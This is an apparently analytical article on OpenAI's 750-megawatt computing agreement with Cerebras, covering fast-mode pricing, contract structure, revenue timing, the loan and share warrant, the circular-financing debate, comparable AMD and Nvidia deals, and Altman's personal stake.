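| Mode | Speed | Output price per million tokens, standard and fast | Cost per hour of waiting saved |
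|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Fast | 1.5 times | $30 and $75 | $26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Fast | 2.5 times | $30 and $60 | $10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast | 8 times | $10 and $60 | $11 |

If a GPT-6.1 Sol task reads five new input tokens for every token it writes, the cost per hour saved doubles to about $22, which is still well below what a company pays for an hour of a programmer's time in the United States. The fast modes are good value for someone who waits for the output. They are worth less to someone who works on another task in the meantime, and almost nothing for a job that runs overnight.

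A customer could also spend the money on a better model. GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast costs 20% more than standard GPT-6 Astra, which costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Customers who choose Ultrafast give up a little quality for much faster answers. Cerebras also competes with smaller models, as well as with faster GPUs, because customers who want to spend less can use a small model for the simple parts of a job. OpenAI suggests letting GPT-5.6 Sol plan a programming task and handing the well-defined steps to GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model in that generation.

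The Cerebras version of GPT-5.6 Sol had no published price at launch, but the task times give a rough idea of how much extra OpenAI could charge for it. The hour-long task described earlier generates about 170,000 tokens, which would cost $10 at the price of GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast. Cerebras's higher speed would save about three more minutes. Those minutes are worth about $3 to a customer whose time is worth $60 an hour, so that customer should be willing to pay slightly over a quarter more than for the GPU version. During an outage that costs thousands of dollars a minute, the same three minutes would be worth thousands of dollars. The value of Cerebras's remaining speed lead depends on how many of OpenAI's customers have work that urgent.

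It is harder to tell whether OpenAI makes money on fast tokens, because their price doesn't show what they cost to produce. If GPU time per token rose as steeply with speed for GPT-6.1 Sol as in SemiAnalysis's example, it would rise by more than the sixfold increase in price. OpenAI may have found a much better tradeoff between speed and GPU time with newer GPUs and software, or it may accept a lower profit on these tokens to attract demanding customers.

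Cerebras has limited room to lower its prices. In the second quarter, it kept 41% of its revenue after direct costs, on a measure that leaves out data-center costs passed on to customers, stock-based pay and the accounting cost of customer warrants. It forecast 38 to 40% for the third quarter. Getting more tokens from each machine would help OpenAI far more than a discount. If moving prefill to AMD's GPUs gave OpenAI's leading models anything close to the fivefold gain, speed would become affordable for many tasks that are not urgent enough to justify it now.

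## What a purchase of 750 megawatts consists of

OpenAI bought the use of Cerebras's machines for three or four years at a time. Most of the detailed terms come from Cerebras's May 2026 prospectus.

### Between buying chips and renting a cloud

The agreement combines features of buying chips and using an ordinary cloud service. A company that buys chips has to house and power them, and it bears the loss if they sit idle. An ordinary cloud customer pays by the hour or by the token, with electricity included in the price, and can often stop at short notice.

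| | Buying chips | Ordinary cloud rental | The agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the machines | Customer | Provider | Cerebras |
| Who finds the data center | Customer | Provider | Cerebras |
| Who pays for rent and power | Customer | Provider, out of its price | Cerebras, which OpenAI then reimburses |
| What the customer pays for | Hardware | Hours or tokens used | Capacity, whether used or not |
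| Length of commitment | None after the purchase | Often none | Three or four years per tranche |

The obligation to pay for unused capacity is called take-or-pay. It protects Cerebras if OpenAI's customers want less speed than expected, or if OpenAI decides to run a new model on GPUs, as it did with GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast. In either case, OpenAI would still owe the fees for every megawatt Cerebras had delivered.

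OpenAI also reimburses Cerebras for certain data-center costs, including fitting out the building, rent, security, electricity and other utilities. OpenAI therefore bears much of the risk that power becomes more expensive during the contract, a risk that cloud providers normally take. Cerebras counts the reimbursements as revenue and the bills as costs, so the reimbursements increase its sales but add almost nothing to its profit.

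Cerebras expects most of the revenue from the agreement to come from cloud services, but according to the prospectus, the split between cloud and hardware revenue will depend on how OpenAI chooses to receive the capacity. OpenAI could apparently take some of it as equipment, which would make that part more like a chip purchase.

Cerebras keeps one large risk because its leases last longer than OpenAI's commitments. In March 2026, it signed a ten-year lease for a data center in Canada with minimum payments of about $2.2 billion, or $220 million a year. If OpenAI used the whole site for four years and reimbursed the rent, Cerebras would still owe about $1.3 billion for the remaining six years and would need a renewal or a new customer to cover it. According to the prospectus, Cerebras can rarely end such leases early and often faces large penalties if it does.

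### Tranches and the option on more

Cerebras expects to deliver the 750 megawatts in tranches from 2026 to 2028. OpenAI pays for each tranche once it is delivered and keeps it for three or four years, with a right to extend to five years in total. A tranche that starts at the end of 2028 could run until the end of 2033. The prospectus treats the first 250 megawatts as a separate block, which fits a pace of 250 megawatts a year.

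OpenAI also has an option to buy another 1.25 gigawatts, which Cerebras would install in stages by the end of 2030. That would bring the total to 2 gigawatts, slightly more than all the computing capacity OpenAI had in 2025. Before deciding whether to use the option, OpenAI can find out how many customers will pay for fast answers and whether Cerebras can run data centers on this scale.

The option is less convenient for Cerebras, which has to reserve buildings and parts well before it installs any machines. If it prepares for 2 gigawatts and OpenAI stops at 750 megawatts, it could be left with space it does not need, but other companies may take the best sites while it waits for OpenAI to decide. Cerebras has some reason to prepare, because the warrant that lets OpenAI buy Cerebras shares vests in full only if OpenAI takes all 2 gigawatts.

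### If Cerebras delivers late

Cerebras must deliver each tranche by a set date. Unless the companies agree otherwise, it must also spread the capacity over a specified number of data centers, provide a minimum amount at each campus, and meet requirements for physical security and cybersecurity. Spreading the capacity protects OpenAI if one site fails, but these conditions rule out many small or old buildings that Cerebras might otherwise use.

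OpenAI can terminate part or all of the agreement if Cerebras misses the delivery dates or if the service, once delivered, falls far enough below the promised standard. Termination could force Cerebras to repay OpenAI's $1 billion loan immediately. Smaller failures can require Cerebras to give credits or refunds.

Cerebras leases its data centers from other companies, and it warns that a landlord's delay may not excuse its own. Any compensation from the landlord may also be less than what Cerebras owes its customer. The company has already had disputes with data-center providers that proved unsatisfactory. Many buildings also need extensive work before they can house its water-cooled machines.

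OpenAI's right to terminate gives it considerable power over the schedule, though it might not use that right after a short delay. Every supplier of AI computing was short of space in 2026, so OpenAI could not easily have replaced the lost capacity, especially with equally fast machines. It would more likely use the right to negotiate a lower price or better terms. The accounts also allow for OpenAI itself asking to change the timing, which would delay Cerebras's revenue.

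### Exclusivity and joint design

The restriction on dealing with named competitors of OpenAI covers selling them certain products and services, supporting them and working with them. Cerebras includes the restriction among its business risks but does not disclose the competitors' names. It says the restriction may reduce its sales to leading AI companies and make it harder to find a wider range of customers.

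The clause still allows Cerebras to do some business with large AI companies. In March 2026, three months after signing with OpenAI, Cerebras agreed to install machines in AWS's data centers. Amazon develops its own language models and sells access to other companies' models. Either Amazon is not on OpenAI's list, or the restriction covers only some kinds of business. The AWS terms also include exclusivity provisions, so Cerebras has to make sure its promises to the two customers don't conflict.

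Exclusivity is worth most to OpenAI while Cerebras's machines are much faster than the alternatives. OpenAI can then keep a listed rival from offering the same speed, even if OpenAI has not yet found the best use for it. The benefit shrinks as GPU services catch up, because the rival can buy nearly the same speed elsewhere. Exclusivity hurts Cerebras most in the long run, because only a few companies buy computing by the hundred megawatts and most of them compete with OpenAI.

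Designing future models and hardware together, as planned, could make it easier to move OpenAI's models from GPUs to Cerebras's machines. For example, OpenAI could choose a model whose layers divide evenly among the wafers, or one with a smaller KV cache. Cerebras could adjust the memory and connections of a later chip to suit models that OpenAI has not yet released.

Cerebras calls GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark an example of this joint work. But the model appeared seven weeks after the companies signed, on a chip Cerebras had designed years earlier, so the cooperation can hardly have influenced the hardware. New chips take years to develop, and Cerebras is due to install the last of the 750 megawatts in 2028, so joint hardware design will probably matter more for the optional capacity.

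Close cooperation with one customer also has drawbacks. Cerebras warns in its prospectus that features built for one customer may take up many engineers and may not suit the others. OpenAI is so much larger than Cerebras's other customers that its needs will probably come first.

### Whether the price was $10 billion or $20 billion

Cerebras's accounts suggest that the contract was worth more than $20 billion from the start. Reports in January had put it at more than $10 billion, so when Gardizy and Pau of The Information reported more than $20 billion in April, OpenAI appeared to have doubled its order.

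The main evidence is Cerebras's remaining performance obligations, the revenue that customers have contracted for but the company has not yet earned. These were $24.6 billion on December 31, 2025, two weeks before the announcement. Cerebras attributes "a significant amount" of this to OpenAI. If OpenAI's share had been only about $10 billion, other customers would have accounted for more than $14 billion, at a company with $510 million in annual revenue. AWS was not one of them, because it did not sign until March.

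The later figures do not show a doubling either. Remaining performance obligations were $25.4 billion on June 30, only $0.8 billion higher. Another $10 billion from OpenAI would have raised them far more. The accounts also list important events between the end of December and March 31, including the Canadian lease and the AWS deal, but no expansion of the OpenAI contract.

The price rose, but the quantity did not change. In its first-quarter results, published in June, Cerebras (2026) valued the deal "for 750MW" at more than $20 billion. That price therefore excludes the optional 1.25 gigawatts, which would cost another $33 billion at the same rate.

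The figure in the January reports was therefore far too low, although "more than $10 billion" was literally true. The reporters' sources may have known an earlier version of the terms or counted only some of the payments.

The cost of the machines is further evidence for the higher figure. The wafer in a CS-3 draws 25 kilowatts, so the contracted power could run at most:

750,000 kilowatts ÷ 25 kilowatts = 30,000 systems

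Xie and colleagues estimated that the parts for one CS-3 and its server cost $450,000. The table compares that estimate with what OpenAI would pay at each price, assuming it keeps every tranche for four years.

| | At $10 billion | At $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Price per megawatt | $13.3 million | $26.7 million |
| Price per megawatt per year | $3.3 million | $6.7 million |
| Price per CS-3, over four years | $333,000 | $667,000 |
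| Time to recover the cost of parts | 5.4 years | 2.7 years |

At the lower price, Cerebras would not recover the cost of the parts even if OpenAI extended every tranche to the five-year maximum. At the higher price, it would recover the cost within three years and have some income left for staff, development and profit.

The real number of systems will be lower than 30,000 because pumps, servers and network equipment also use electricity, as will any GPUs that Cerebras installs for prefill. If this other equipment used a quarter of the power, the rest would run 22,500 systems. At $10 billion, Cerebras would still need just over four years to recover the cost of those systems' parts.

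Cerebras will probably also deliver some of the capacity with the CS-4. At 125 to 135 kilowatts for each three-wafer rack, 750 megawatts could power 16,700 to 18,000 wafers. OpenAI would get fewer wafers for its money, but each would be about twice as fast. Because OpenAI is buying capacity measured in megawatts, the amount of text it can generate for $20 billion depends heavily on which machines Cerebras installs.

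OpenAI's total bill may be well above $20 billion. The $24.6 billion in remaining performance obligations includes reimbursed data-center costs for only the first 250 megawatts. Cerebras leaves out these costs for the other 500 megawatts because it cannot yet estimate them reliably. If rent and electricity together cost $200 per kilowatt per month, which is an assumption, those 500 megawatts would add $1.2 billion a year, or $4.8 billion over four years.

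### Why most of the revenue comes after 2027

At the end of 2025, Cerebras expected to earn only about 15% of its $24.6 billion (about $3.7 billion) by the end of 2027, another 43% (about $10.6 billion) in 2028 and 2029, and the remaining 42% (about $10.3 billion) after that.

The first share is low because Cerebras must record the revenue from a tranche day by day, as OpenAI receives the service, rather than all at once when it switches on the machines. A tranche that starts in December 2027 and lasts four years produces only about 2% of its revenue by the end of that month.

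A simple calculation shows how much this delays the total. Suppose Cerebras delivers 250 megawatts a year, spread evenly over each year, and every megawatt earns the same amount per year:

- The 2026 capacity operates for half of 2026 on average and all of 2027, which gives 125 + 250 = 375 megawatt-years.
- The 2027 capacity operates for half of 2027 on average, which gives 125 megawatt-years.
- The 2028 capacity contributes nothing before 2028.

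The total by the end of 2027 is 500 megawatt-years. With four-year terms, the whole contract covers 750 × 4 = 3,000 megawatt-years, so Cerebras would have earned 17% of the fees by then. With three-year terms, the contract covers 2,250 megawatt-years and the share would be 22%.

| Period | Cerebras's forecast | Calculation with four-year terms | Calculation with three-year terms |
|---|---|---|---|
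| 2026–2027 | 15% | 17% | 22% |
| 2028–2029 | 43% | 46% | 56% |
| 2030 and later | 42% | 38% | 22% |

Four-year terms fit the forecast much better, which suggests that most tranches will last four years. The forecast still runs slightly later than the calculation, which would happen if Cerebras expected to deliver more of each year's capacity in the second half of the year. The match is only approximate because the $24.6 billion also includes other customers' contracts.

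The low share for 2026 and 2027 is therefore consistent with a firm commitment from OpenAI, but it means Cerebras has to spend heavily before most of the money arrives. At $450,000 each, the parts for 30,000 systems would cost $13.5 billion. Cerebras held $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, after its stock-market listing. Fees from the early tranches will have to help pay for the later ones, so a delay at the start could also leave Cerebras short of money for the rest.

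### Finding the buildings

Cerebras was a small tenant at the end of 2025, with $319 million in future payments due on its existing leases and another $344 million in signed leases that had not yet started. More than two-thirds of its lease costs that year came from leases of less than a year, which are quick to arrange but give little security. The Canadian lease it signed in March was worth more than three times all its earlier commitments combined. The landlord also bought $15 million of Cerebras's shares.

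Landlords want assurance that a young company can pay rent for ten years. In April, Cerebras arranged a $250 million credit line that it could at first use only for bank guarantees to landlords and developers. It later expanded the line to $850 million.

By June, the shortage of space was affecting profits. Dina (2026), in *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites*, reported that the shares fell 10% after the first-quarter results because the shortage was reducing margins, even though revenue had nearly doubled. In the second quarter, Cerebras kept 41% of its core revenue after direct costs, down from 47% in the first. For cloud services alone, the figure fell from about 53% to 42%. Cerebras had warned of lower margins in its prospectus, since it was paying extra to make capacity available sooner.

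In August, Cerebras reported that it had more than 600 megawatts in operation or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027. It also described "gigawatts" of further opportunities, for which it had not signed leases. At 250 megawatts a year, OpenAI would need 500 of the 600 megawatts by the end of 2027, leaving about 100 for Cerebras's other customers. Even if OpenAI received all 600, Cerebras would need at least another 150 for 2028.

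### Building the machines

At 25 kilowatts per CS-3 system, 250 megawatts a year would require up to 10,000 systems. Contractors assemble the systems around TSMC's wafers. In August, Cerebras reported new production lines at three of these contractors (Flex, Sanmina and Rocket EMS) and expected its manufacturing capacity to grow more than tenfold during 2026. It did not say how many systems this would produce.

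The supply of wafers also looked more secure. In May, Cerebras warned in its prospectus that it bought almost all its parts and manufacturing through individual orders, without guaranteed volumes. By August, it said it had secured the TSMC wafers it needed for continued growth.

Cerebras's design avoids several parts that were scarce in 2026. It needs neither HBM nor the packaging process that joins HBM to a GPU, and its 5-nanometer wafers do not use TSMC's scarce 3-nanometer capacity. Cerebras still depends on single suppliers for some other components, and a shortage of any of these could stop production even with plenty of wafers.

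### How much is running

Cerebras combines operating and future capacity in its 600-megawatt figure, so the amount in operation has to be estimated. Its accounts for the second quarter of 2026 allow three rough calculations.

| Evidence | Calculation | Implied capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center costs that OpenAI reimbursed | $14.5 million ÷ 3 months ÷ $200 per kilowatt | 24 megawatts, for OpenAI |
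| Equipment purchases from January 2025 to June 2026 | $932 million ÷ $450,000 × 25 kilowatts | 52 megawatts, for all customers |
| Core cloud revenue | $128 million × 4 quarters ÷ $6.7 million per megawatt per year | 77 megawatts, if OpenAI were the only cloud customer |

The first calculation uses the same assumed cost of rent and electricity as before, and the second assumes that Cerebras spent all the money on CS-3 systems. The third is probably too high, because Cerebras had many other cloud customers. All three are imprecise, but they suggest that a few tens of megawatts were running for OpenAI in mid-2026, less than a tenth of the order.

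OpenAI's capacity was nevertheless growing. The reimbursed costs rose from $4.1 million in the first quarter to $14.5 million in the second. The small amount of capacity also helps explain why OpenAI could offer GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast to only a few customers in August.

Cerebras's cloud revenue was $141.9 million in the third quarter, up a modest 13% from the second, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Hardware revenue was $68.9 million, down from $96.8 million a year earlier. Total revenue was slightly below what analysts had expected.

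Cerebras still raised its forecast of core revenue for 2026 from $880–890 million to $940–960 million. Core revenue was $401 million in the first half and can have been at most $247 million in the third quarter, so fourth-quarter revenue would have to be at least $292 million to meet the new forecast. That increase would probably require a lot of new capacity, unless it came from hardware sales. Even so, on these figures it looks unlikely that 250 megawatts will be in operation by the end of 2026.

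Cerebras's target for 2027 will be harder to meet. In August, the company planned to more than triple its revenue that year, to at least $2.6 billion based on its forecast at the time. If all of that revenue came from cloud capacity sold at OpenAI's price, Cerebras would need an average of about 400 megawatts in operation over the year, five to eight times the estimated capacity serving all its customers in mid-2026. Hardware sales would reduce the amount needed, but most of the growth depends on how quickly Cerebras can turn its leases into working data centers.

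## The loan, the warrant and the charge of circular financing

Cerebras has to pay for machines and buildings long before it receives most of OpenAI's fees. OpenAI lent it about $1 billion to help cover the gap, and Cerebras gave OpenAI a warrant, the right to buy up to 33.4 million shares for almost nothing. The companies did not disclose the loan or the warrant in January. In April, Gardizy and Pau reported that OpenAI would receive warrants in what they called an "unusual deal". Cerebras published the details in its prospectus a month later.

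### The loan

The companies agreed on the loan in December 2025 together with the main contract, and OpenAI paid out $1,004.6 million in January. Cerebras may use the money only to build what it needs to serve OpenAI.

The loan carries 6% annual interest. Cerebras can repay it in cash or by providing computing capacity, hardware or other services, and OpenAI waives the interest on whatever Cerebras repays without cash. On the full amount, that waiver is worth about $60 million a year. Cerebras has to deliver the capacity anyway, so it has little reason to pay in cash, and the loan works much like an advance payment.

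Cerebras says it is scheduled to repay the loan in equal installments over three years, starting after it has delivered all of the first 250 megawatts and ending no later than December 31, 2032. But it began repaying at once, crediting $21.6 million of its bills to OpenAI against the loan in the first quarter of 2026, according to its report for that quarter, *Form 10-Q* (2026). By June 30, the balance was down to $918.2 million.

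Cerebras classed $736 million of that balance as due within a year, more than twice what three equal installments would require. It apparently expected to repay most of the loan quickly by supplying OpenAI with computing capacity. At the contract's price of about $6.7 million per megawatt per year, $736 million would pay for an average of 110 megawatts over the year, well above the few tens of megawatts probably running for OpenAI in mid-2026.

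OpenAI's security for the loan is limited. It has first claim on a special bank account that holds the borrowed money, and it can take control of the account if the main contract ends for almost any reason other than OpenAI's own breach. But the balance falls as Cerebras spends the money. At the end of June, Cerebras held $685 million in restricted cash of all kinds, at least $233 million less than it owed OpenAI.

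The loan helped Cerebras most at the start, when it nearly doubled the company's cash and short-term investments. Cerebras no longer needed the money after it listed on the stock market.

Accounting rules treat a large early payment from a customer as borrowing, so Cerebras has to record interest on it even if it pays none. It recorded $19.7 million in the second quarter, about 8% a year on the average balance. That rate is a rough guide to what Cerebras would have paid for similar funding elsewhere. Cerebras adds the same amount to the revenue it will report as it delivers the service, so the loan slightly increases its later sales figures.

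### The warrant

OpenAI's warrant lets it buy 33,445,026 Cerebras shares at $0.00001 each, or about $334 in total. These are Class N shares, which carry no votes. They generally become ordinary Class A shares, with one vote each, when the holder sells them. OpenAI can require Cerebras to register the shares for sale to the public.

OpenAI earns the shares in steps, a process called vesting. The table shows the value of each step at $82.02 a share, the December 2025 value that Cerebras uses in its accounts, and at $185, the price in its stock-market listing.

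| What OpenAI earns the shares for | Shares | Value at $82.02 | Value at $185 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying out the loan | 4.5 million | $366 million | $825 million |
| Cerebras reaching a market value of $40 billion, or OpenAI paying a certain amount in fees | 5.6 million | $457 million | $1,031 million |
| Delivery of the 750 megawatts | 8.8 million (estimate) | $720 million | $1,624 million |
| Delivery of the optional 1.25 gigawatts | 14.6 million (estimate) | $1,200 million | $2,707 million |
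| Total | 33.4 million | $2,743 million | $6,187 million |

Cerebras gives only a total for all deliveries, 23.4 million shares, which the table divides in proportion to the megawatts. The warrant expires in December 2035 or shortly after OpenAI has no purchase commitments or payments left under the contract, whichever comes first.

The loan shares vested in January, and the market-value shares probably vested by the end of June. Cerebras had about 226.5 million shares in mid-June, so any share price above $177 put its market value over the $40 billion threshold. It had sold shares at $185 in May. The contract uses a 30-day average price, so a single day above $177 would not have been enough.

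The balance sheet also suggests that these shares had vested. Cerebras records an asset for customer warrants. In the first quarter it added $365.8 million to that asset, which equals the number of loan shares multiplied by $82.02. In the second quarter it added about $657 million. A new warrant for G42, the Abu Dhabi company, can account for at most $306 million of this, even with its shares valued at the listing price. OpenAI's market-value shares would account for $457 million, leaving about $120 for each of G42's shares, which is plausible.

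OpenAI reportedly disclosed a stake of 4.2% in an ownership filing in August. The two steps together come to 10.0 million shares, which gives the same percentage:

10.0 million ÷ (226.5 million + 10.0 million) = 4.2%

The match assumes that OpenAI counted all classes of Cerebras's shares. The loan shares alone would be 1.9%. If OpenAI earned the whole warrant and nothing else changed, it would own about 13% of the company.

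### A discount paid in shares

OpenAI receives the shares for buying capacity, so the warrant is in effect a discount. At the listing price, the shares linked to the 750 megawatts are worth about $3.5 billion, or 17% of the $20 billion purchase. That would lower the price per megawatt from $26.7 million to about $22 million. At the shares' December value, the discount is just under 8%.

The discount changes with Cerebras's share price. Each $10 change in the price changes the value of the full warrant by about $334 million. *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the shares rose 17% after Cerebras's third-quarter results in November. From a starting price of $185, a rise of that size would add more than $1 billion to the warrant's value.

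Cerebras's other shareholders bear the cost of the warrant, because each new share reduces their portion of the company. Without the OpenAI contract, however, the company might have been worth much less. In December 2025, the month it signed the contract, Cerebras bought back shares from employees at $36.23 each. Investors paid $89.02 a share in January and February. Part of that increase probably came from the contract, so the warrant gave OpenAI some of the value its order created.

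Cerebras has also given warrants to other large customers. G42 received two, in December 2025 and April 2026, which let it buy a total of 3.5 million shares at one cent each. Amazon's cloud division is due to receive one for up to 2.7 million shares, but it would pay $100 per share and must buy far more than its initial order to earn them. At a share price of $185, Amazon's warrant would be worth at most $229 million. OpenAI got much better terms, in line with the size of its order.

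### How the warrant lowers reported revenue

When a company gives shares to a customer in return for orders, US accounting rules treat the value of the shares as a reduction in price. Cerebras therefore subtracts it from revenue. The process has three steps:

1. Cerebras values each share at $82.02, the figure from December 2025, and does not change it when the market price moves.
2. When OpenAI earns a group of shares, Cerebras records their total value as an asset.
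3. As it earns revenue from the contract, it reduces the asset and its reported revenue by the same amount. For the shares earned by March 2026, this will continue until October 2031.

Cerebras also publishes core revenue, which adds the warrant cost back and leaves out the data-center costs that customers reimburse. Cerebras reported the following figures for the second quarter of 2026:

| $ million | Hardware | Cloud and other services | Total |
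|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue under standard accounting | 54.1 | 126.0 | 180.1 |
| Minus reimbursed data-center costs | 0 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Plus warrant cost | 28.0 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| Core revenue | 82.1 | 127.7 | 209.9 |

Cerebras's revenue rose 74% from a year earlier under standard accounting and 103% on the core measure. The share of revenue left after direct costs was 14% under standard accounting and 41% on the core measure, which also excludes stock-based pay.

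The $44.3 million covers all customers, so OpenAI's warrant accounts for only part of it. Almost two-thirds of the $44.3 million reduced hardware revenue. Because Cerebras supplies OpenAI mainly through the cloud, OpenAI's part was probably no more than the remaining $16.2 million. In the first quarter, OpenAI's part was $0.8 million of the $2.1 million total.

The warrant cost was $36.4 million in the third quarter. Reported revenue was $210.8 million, according to 24/7 Wall St., and core revenue was $230.9 million, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026). These figures imply that customers reimbursed about $16.3 million of data-center costs, slightly more than in the second quarter.

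Core revenue is closer to what Cerebras bills its customers for computing, so it is useful for following demand, but it leaves out the cost of shares given to customers. The standard figure better shows what Cerebras earns from a sale after the discount. Even that figure understates the discount if the shares are worth $185, because OpenAI's shares are still recorded in the accounts at $82.02 each.

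OpenAI's warrant will reduce Cerebras's reported revenue by more as deliveries increase. By the estimate above, the shares linked to the 750 megawatts will reduce it by about $1.5 billion over the life of the contract.

### The charge of circular financing

Circular financing is an arrangement in which companies that trade with each other also fund each other, so that money or shares from one help to pay for its sales to the other. Critics have applied the term to several of OpenAI's supply deals. Their argument has five parts:

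1. A supplier and its customer exchange money or shares as well as goods.
2. The customer's orders depend partly on this support, so they are weaker evidence of real demand.
3. Investors treat the orders as ordinary demand and pay more for the supplier's shares.
4. The higher share price provides money for further orders.
5. If the public buys less AI than expected, all the companies in the circle lose money at the same time.

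The OpenAI–Cerebras agreement clearly involves an exchange of this kind, since OpenAI lent Cerebras money and Cerebras gave OpenAI shares. The claim that OpenAI's orders depend on Cerebras's support is much weaker. Cerebras gave OpenAI no cash, and even at the listing price, the shares cover only about a sixth of the purchase, so OpenAI has to find the rest elsewhere.

The option on more capacity is a good test of the circular financing charge, because OpenAI is still free to refuse it. The extra 1.25 gigawatts would cost about $33 billion at the current rate and would earn OpenAI shares worth $2.7 billion at $185 a share, a discount of 8%. Cerebras's share price would have to reach almost $2,300 for the shares to cover the full cost. An 8% discount could lead OpenAI to choose Cerebras over another supplier, but it is unlikely to make OpenAI buy capacity it does not need.

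Investors had a fair chance to judge the orders from at least the spring, when Cerebras described the loan, the warrant and its dependence on OpenAI in its prospectus before selling shares to the public. OpenAI had also contributed little to reported sales by then. The agreement brought in $16.9 million in the first quarter, about 9% of Cerebras's revenue. The concern about circular financing applies more to the $25 billion in contracted future revenue, much of which is due to come from OpenAI.

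OpenAI's contract helped raise Cerebras's market value above $40 billion, which probably gave OpenAI another 5.6 million shares. If OpenAI sold them and used the cash to pay Cerebras, stock market investors would be paying part of OpenAI's bill. At $185 each, the 10.0 million shares from the two steps would bring in almost $1.9 billion. OpenAI had not used any of the warrant by the end of March.

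The risk of shared losses is the most serious part of the charge. If sales fell short of expectations, OpenAI might struggle to pay Cerebras. Cerebras's shares would probably fall, and OpenAI's stake would lose value just when OpenAI needed money. The loan and the warrant add to this risk, but most of it would exist without them because Cerebras depends on one very large customer.

Defenders of such deals reply that customers often fund their suppliers' capacity. A small manufacturer may be unable to pay for a factory that mainly serves one buyer, while the buyer may have more cash or better access to credit. G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi also paid Cerebras in advance for its systems. Cerebras held $354 million in customer deposits at the end of 2025.

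The reply is convincing for the loan. OpenAI risked its own money on Cerebras's ability to deliver, which a company would be unlikely to do for capacity it did not want. When Cerebras deducts OpenAI's bills from the loan balance, it earns revenue without receiving new cash, but OpenAI already supplied that cash through the loan.

That explanation fits the warrant less well, because OpenAI received only 13% of the shares for providing the loan. The rest depend on OpenAI buying capacity or on Cerebras's market value. The warrant is easier to justify as a discount for a very large order, and Cerebras could offer that discount without spending cash it needed for construction.

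### AMD's warrant and Nvidia's investment

OpenAI's arrangements with two other suppliers help show which features make a deal circular. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million of its shares, roughly a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares as it installs up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs and as AMD's share price passes a series of targets, the last being $600.

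Nvidia's plan worked in the opposite direction, with the supplier investing in its customer. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent, rather than a final contract, under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as OpenAI installed each gigawatt of Nvidia's systems. In February 2026, Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI's funding round, much less than the letter had described.

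| | Cerebras | AMD | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the supplier gives OpenAI | Warrant for up to 33.4 million shares | Warrant for up to 160 million shares | Cash, in return for OpenAI shares |
| What OpenAI gives besides orders | Loan of about $1 billion | Nothing comparable | Its own shares |
| Main conditions | Loan, market value or fees, deliveries | Installations and share-price targets | Installations, under the 2025 plan |
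| Who bears the cost if the customer's business fails | Cerebras's shareholders, and OpenAI as lender | AMD's shareholders | Nvidia, as an investor in OpenAI |

Nvidia's investment fits the charge of circular financing best. OpenAI can use Nvidia's cash to buy Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia then reports the money as revenue. Under the 2025 plan, each installation would have released more cash for the next one. Nvidia receives OpenAI shares in return, but Nvidia then depends on OpenAI's success for both sales and the value of its investment.

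The accounting also differs. Cerebras and AMD have to subtract the value of their warrants from revenue, so their accounts show at least part of the discount. An investment at a fair price normally leaves the supplier's revenue unchanged, so Nvidia's sales figures alone would not show how much of OpenAI's spending Nvidia had helped to fund.

AMD's warrant is closer to Cerebras's, but OpenAI can earn all of it only if AMD's shares reach successive price targets. Only a sixth of the shares in Cerebras's warrant depend on a market-value target, and OpenAI could have earned those through its payments instead. Most of the Cerebras warrant therefore rewards OpenAI for taking capacity, which makes it more like a volume discount.

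OpenAI could also spend some of the $30 billion from Nvidia on Cerebras's machines, so Nvidia may be helping to fund purchases from a competitor. An investor judging whether Cerebras will receive its $20 billion therefore has to look at all of OpenAI's sources of funding.

### Altman's personal stake

The warrant belongs to OpenAI, but Altman and Brockman also own Cerebras shares personally. At the listing price, Altman's shares were worth $16.5 million and Brockman's about $14.4 million.

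Altman owns about 0.04% of Cerebras. If OpenAI had paid $1 billion too much and all of it had reached Cerebras's shareholders, his portion would have been about $400,000. He had more to gain from OpenAI signing a contract than from it overpaying. Cerebras's share price rose from $36.23 to $89.02 around the time of the announcement, which added $4.7 million to the value of his holding, although the contract may not explain all of the rise.

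These sums are small beside a $20 billion contract and do not show that Altman influenced the terms for his own benefit. He still had a conflict of interest, because he headed the buyer and stood to gain personally from its choice of supplier. Companies usually handle such conflicts by having the executive disclose the holding and stay out of the decision, while directors with no stake approve the deal.

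OpenAI's board said in March 2024 that it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, after a review of Altman's brief removal as chief executive the previous November. In its January 2026 announcement of the Cerebras deal, OpenAI did not mention his shares or say whether he had taken part in the negotiations, so outsiders cannot tell how it applied the policy.

Cerebras's policy on deals with insiders took effect only when the company listed on the stock market, after it had signed with OpenAI. The policy requires independent directors to approve transactions above $120,000 with Cerebras's executives, directors and holders of more than 5% of any class of its voting shares, or with their close relatives and companies. Altman's holding is far too small for the policy to cover him, so OpenAI's board was responsible for managing his conflict of interest.

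## Where Cerebras fits among OpenAI's suppliers

At least eight companies have large agreements to supply OpenAI with chips or data centers, and Cerebras's is among the smallest by both power and price. In the January announcement, Sachin Katti described OpenAI's approach as building a "resilient portfolio". He had joined OpenAI from Intel two months earlier and, according to Tom's Hardware, oversees its choice of chips.

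OpenAI wants to run each kind of work on suitable hardware, secure enough capacity, and avoid depending on one supplier's prices, especially Nvidia's. Cerebras helps mainly with the first of these aims.

### What OpenAI wants from several suppliers

In January, Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said the company trains its leading models on premium hardware and serves large volumes of ordinary requests on cheaper machines. In August, she added in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that different chips lead in different respects and that the leaders keep changing. She listed Cerebras among OpenAI's suppliers and credited the group with strengths that included low-latency inference.

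Friar wrote in January that OpenAI had relied on a single computing provider three years earlier, and that using several gave it "compute certainty", letting it plan and finance capacity with more confidence. If one supplier is late, OpenAI can still expand with the others. Cerebras offers some protection against such delays because its wafers need neither HBM nor TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity, both of which limit the supply of GPUs.

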